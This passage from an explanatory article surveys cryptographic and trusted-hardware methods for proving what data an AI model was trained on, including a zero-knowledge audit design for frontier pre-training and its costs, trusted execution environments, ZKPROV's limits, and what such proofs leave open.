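| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step that changes only a small add-on to the model | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
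| zkLLMPoT | The model's score on a text of 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

Proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. At that ratio, proving every step of a $100 million training run would cost about $100 billion.

zkLLMPoT is cheaper because it ignores the training altogether. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The order prevents the developer from adjusting the model to suit the test. The 131 seconds is a total for the main operations, which Liang and colleagues benchmarked separately on artificial inputs, and not the time for one complete proof.

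A zkLLMPoT proof could improve the tests that outsiders run, although it does not show which data trained the model. One such test ranks a canary's loss against the losses of the strings its owner did not pick, but commercial services may not provide these losses. The developer could use zkLLMPoT to supply them in a form it cannot fake. At 131 seconds per string, proving the losses for 1,000 strings would take about 36 hours on one GPU.

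### A design for frontier pre-training

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that a developer does not need to prove every calculation. They cite an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge methods would multiply the cost of training about 500,000 times. In their design, published in June 2026, the developer trains almost normally, hashes its intermediate results as it goes, and proves only the parts an auditor picks:

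1. Before training, the developer publishes one hash covering the dataset, the initial weights and a description of the model's architecture and training procedure. The description itself stays secret.
2. The auditor picks random documents from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the committed procedure.
3. During training, the developer hashes six intermediate results in each layer at every step and adds them to a public chain of hashes.
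4. A device installed by the auditor hashes the traffic on the cables between the developer's machines.
5. Once the developer can no longer change a stretch of the chain, the auditor picks steps, and individual numbers within them, at random. The developer reloads its stored weights, reruns those steps, and proves that the numbers are correct.

Without the network device, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never happened. The device also counts the training steps, so the developer cannot secretly train for longer on the same machines.

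The developer could also commit in advance to limits on its data, such as a maximum share that a public classifier flags as hazardous. It would then prove from a random sample that the data met the limit. This is useful for checking a safety filter without opening the dataset, but random samples can miss rare hazards, and a public classifier could help people find them.

#### What the design would cost

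Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer's training costs would rise by 2% to 10% for a 405-billion-parameter model with a training budget of $100 million.

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic repeatable | $1.6 million to $8.2 million | Extrapolated from measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model and eight GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results | $0.5 million to $1.5 million | Estimate that assumes better software |
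| Proofs for 10,610 challenges, most of them small | About $326,000 | Estimate |
| Storing the weights from the latest 100 steps | About $50,000 a year | Estimate |

Nobody has built the full system, and only the slowdown from repeatable arithmetic has been measured in real training. Training took 1.6% longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% longer with sequences of 8,192, so the slowdown would probably be greater with even longer sequences.

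The measurements also cover only one way of dividing the work among chips. Large training runs often also split individual layers between chips, and the repeatable settings for that method cut communication speed by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom software, which still has to be written, to remove most of this slowdown.

Repeatability slowed Gensyn's system far more, to about a fifth of the normal speed. But Gensyn wanted identical results on any manufacturer's chips, so that anyone could be an auditor. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues fix the type of chip and the software, and have the developer do the reruns. Repeatable training can therefore be fairly fast if everyone accepts one hardware setup, but it is still slow if outsiders are to replay it on their own machines.

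#### What still has to work

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, or until mid-2029, and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight. No one has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a whole language model in the arithmetic that AI chips use. The team's first target is a model with a million parameters, and failure would mean redesigning the protocol. Another problem is that an auditor would have to distinguish tampering from random hardware errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a run of this size.

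The design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised parts, though both are important in today's frontier models. It also leaves out training spread over several data centres. Even if the project succeeds on schedule, the first version might verify only part of how a frontier model was made.

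The audit also needs far more checks to catch small amounts of undeclared data. By the paper's formula, a 99% chance of exposing a developer takes seven checks if it trained on twice as much data as it declared, 49 if it trained on 10% more, and about 46,000 if it trained on 0.01% more. The title's claim that verification "is possible" is therefore most convincing for large deceptions, such as hiding how much computing power went into a model, and much less convincing for a few hundred hazardous or stolen documents.

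### Trusted hardware

A developer could instead use the chips that train the model to certify the training. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip where a program can run without the rest of the machine reading or changing it. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that the chip can also prove to a remote party which program it is running, a process called attestation.

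*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models on Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The software hashes the data, runs the training, hashes the resulting weights, and has the chip sign the results. A large dataset does not fit in the protected memory, so a dishonest developer could swap files on the disk during training. To prevent this, the software hashes each record when it reads it. Training software usually reads records in random order, so the system uses a hash that gives the same result in any order, much as numbers add up to the same total in any order. The overhead was below 11% for common operations.

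Measurements of how much protection slows training vary widely. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that each training step took 8.68 times as long on average with four GPUs. For a large version of GPT-2, it took 41.6 times as long, which tuning reduced to about three times. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found an overhead of 10% to 13% when training on eight newer GPUs. Both studies traced the overhead to encrypting messages between chips.

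The newer result is encouraging, but Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai and measured training on a single machine. Frontier developers use thousands of machines, and the two researchers say communication between machines is harder to protect. They did not test whether the protection was secure.

Security is the bigger concern when the developer is under suspicion. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a trend towards trusted hardware with very low overhead, even if it gives up resistance to physical attacks. That trade-off is reasonable for a company that rents machines from a cloud provider and wants to keep its data private. But a frontier developer may control the building and have months to tamper with the chips. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels (leaks through clues such as timing) from their security claims.

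Everyone relying on an attestation must also trust Intel and NVIDIA. A US regulator might accept that, but China might not in an international agreement. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips designed specifically for verification would take six to ten years to develop and deploy.

### Proofs that skip the training

Some systems try to link a model to a dataset without checking the training. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants proof that a medical chatbot learned from its approved records. The hospital makes a cryptographic commitment to the records and signs it. The chatbot company fine-tunes a model and subtracts the old weights from the new ones. It then multiplies the differences by a list of numbers derived from the signed commitment and adds up the results. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the signature is valid and the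 calculation is correct.

Namazi and colleagues report ZKPROV proof times of 0.8 to 1.5 seconds on a laptop for models with 8 to 32 layers, but in their comparison with other systems they list 122 seconds without explaining the difference. They also report exactly the same three times for 8, 16 and 32 layers as for one, two and three datasets, so at least one set of results may be a mistake.

A more fundamental problem is that none of the checks Namazi and colleagues describe depends on how the company obtained the new weights. The checks therefore don't support their claim that a model could hardly have ended up with its weights unless it had learned from the dataset named in the proof. A company could get the hospital's signed records, fine-tune the model on something else, and put the resulting weight differences through the same calculation, and the proof would still pass. Their formal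 soundness test counts a proof as forged only if the company uses a dataset that the hospital never signed. ZKPROV can therefore show that the company had an approved dataset and used it in the calculation, but not that the model learned from it.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose a developer proves that its model was trained only on the dataset with root 62. The dataset could still include pirated novels, because a file's hash is the same whether or not the author agreed to its use. It could also include instructions for enhancing a virus, and the developer's public summary could describe it all as licensed news. Someone has to read or search the files to find out what they contain.

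The proof would make that inspection much more useful. An auditor who finds no hazardous papers in a filtered dataset currently has to trust that the developer trained on that version. With a valid proof, the auditor would know that the model was trained on the inspected files.

The proof also covers only the training it describes. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model can prove what data it added, but the original model's data remains unknown unless that developer supplied a proof too. Similarly, a full history of synthetic data would need proofs for the models that generated it.

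Users need to know that the model they are using is the one whose training data the developer proved. If the weights are downloadable, anyone can compute their hash and compare it with the proven model's. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company could attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, but Xia and colleagues report that proving a 13-billion-parameter model's processing of 2,048 tokens takes nearly 15 minutes. Inspecting the servers or using trusted hardware would be more practical.

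Scientists gain little from a root and a proof alone, because neither contains anything to study. They could benefit if the developer also proved results about the data. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system can attest to statistics about a dataset, so a developer could run an agreed search for benchmark questions inside trusted hardware and publish the signed count. Readers would have good reason to believe the count, but they would need the developer or a regulator to give them access to the data before they could examine the matches or look for reworded questions the search had missed.
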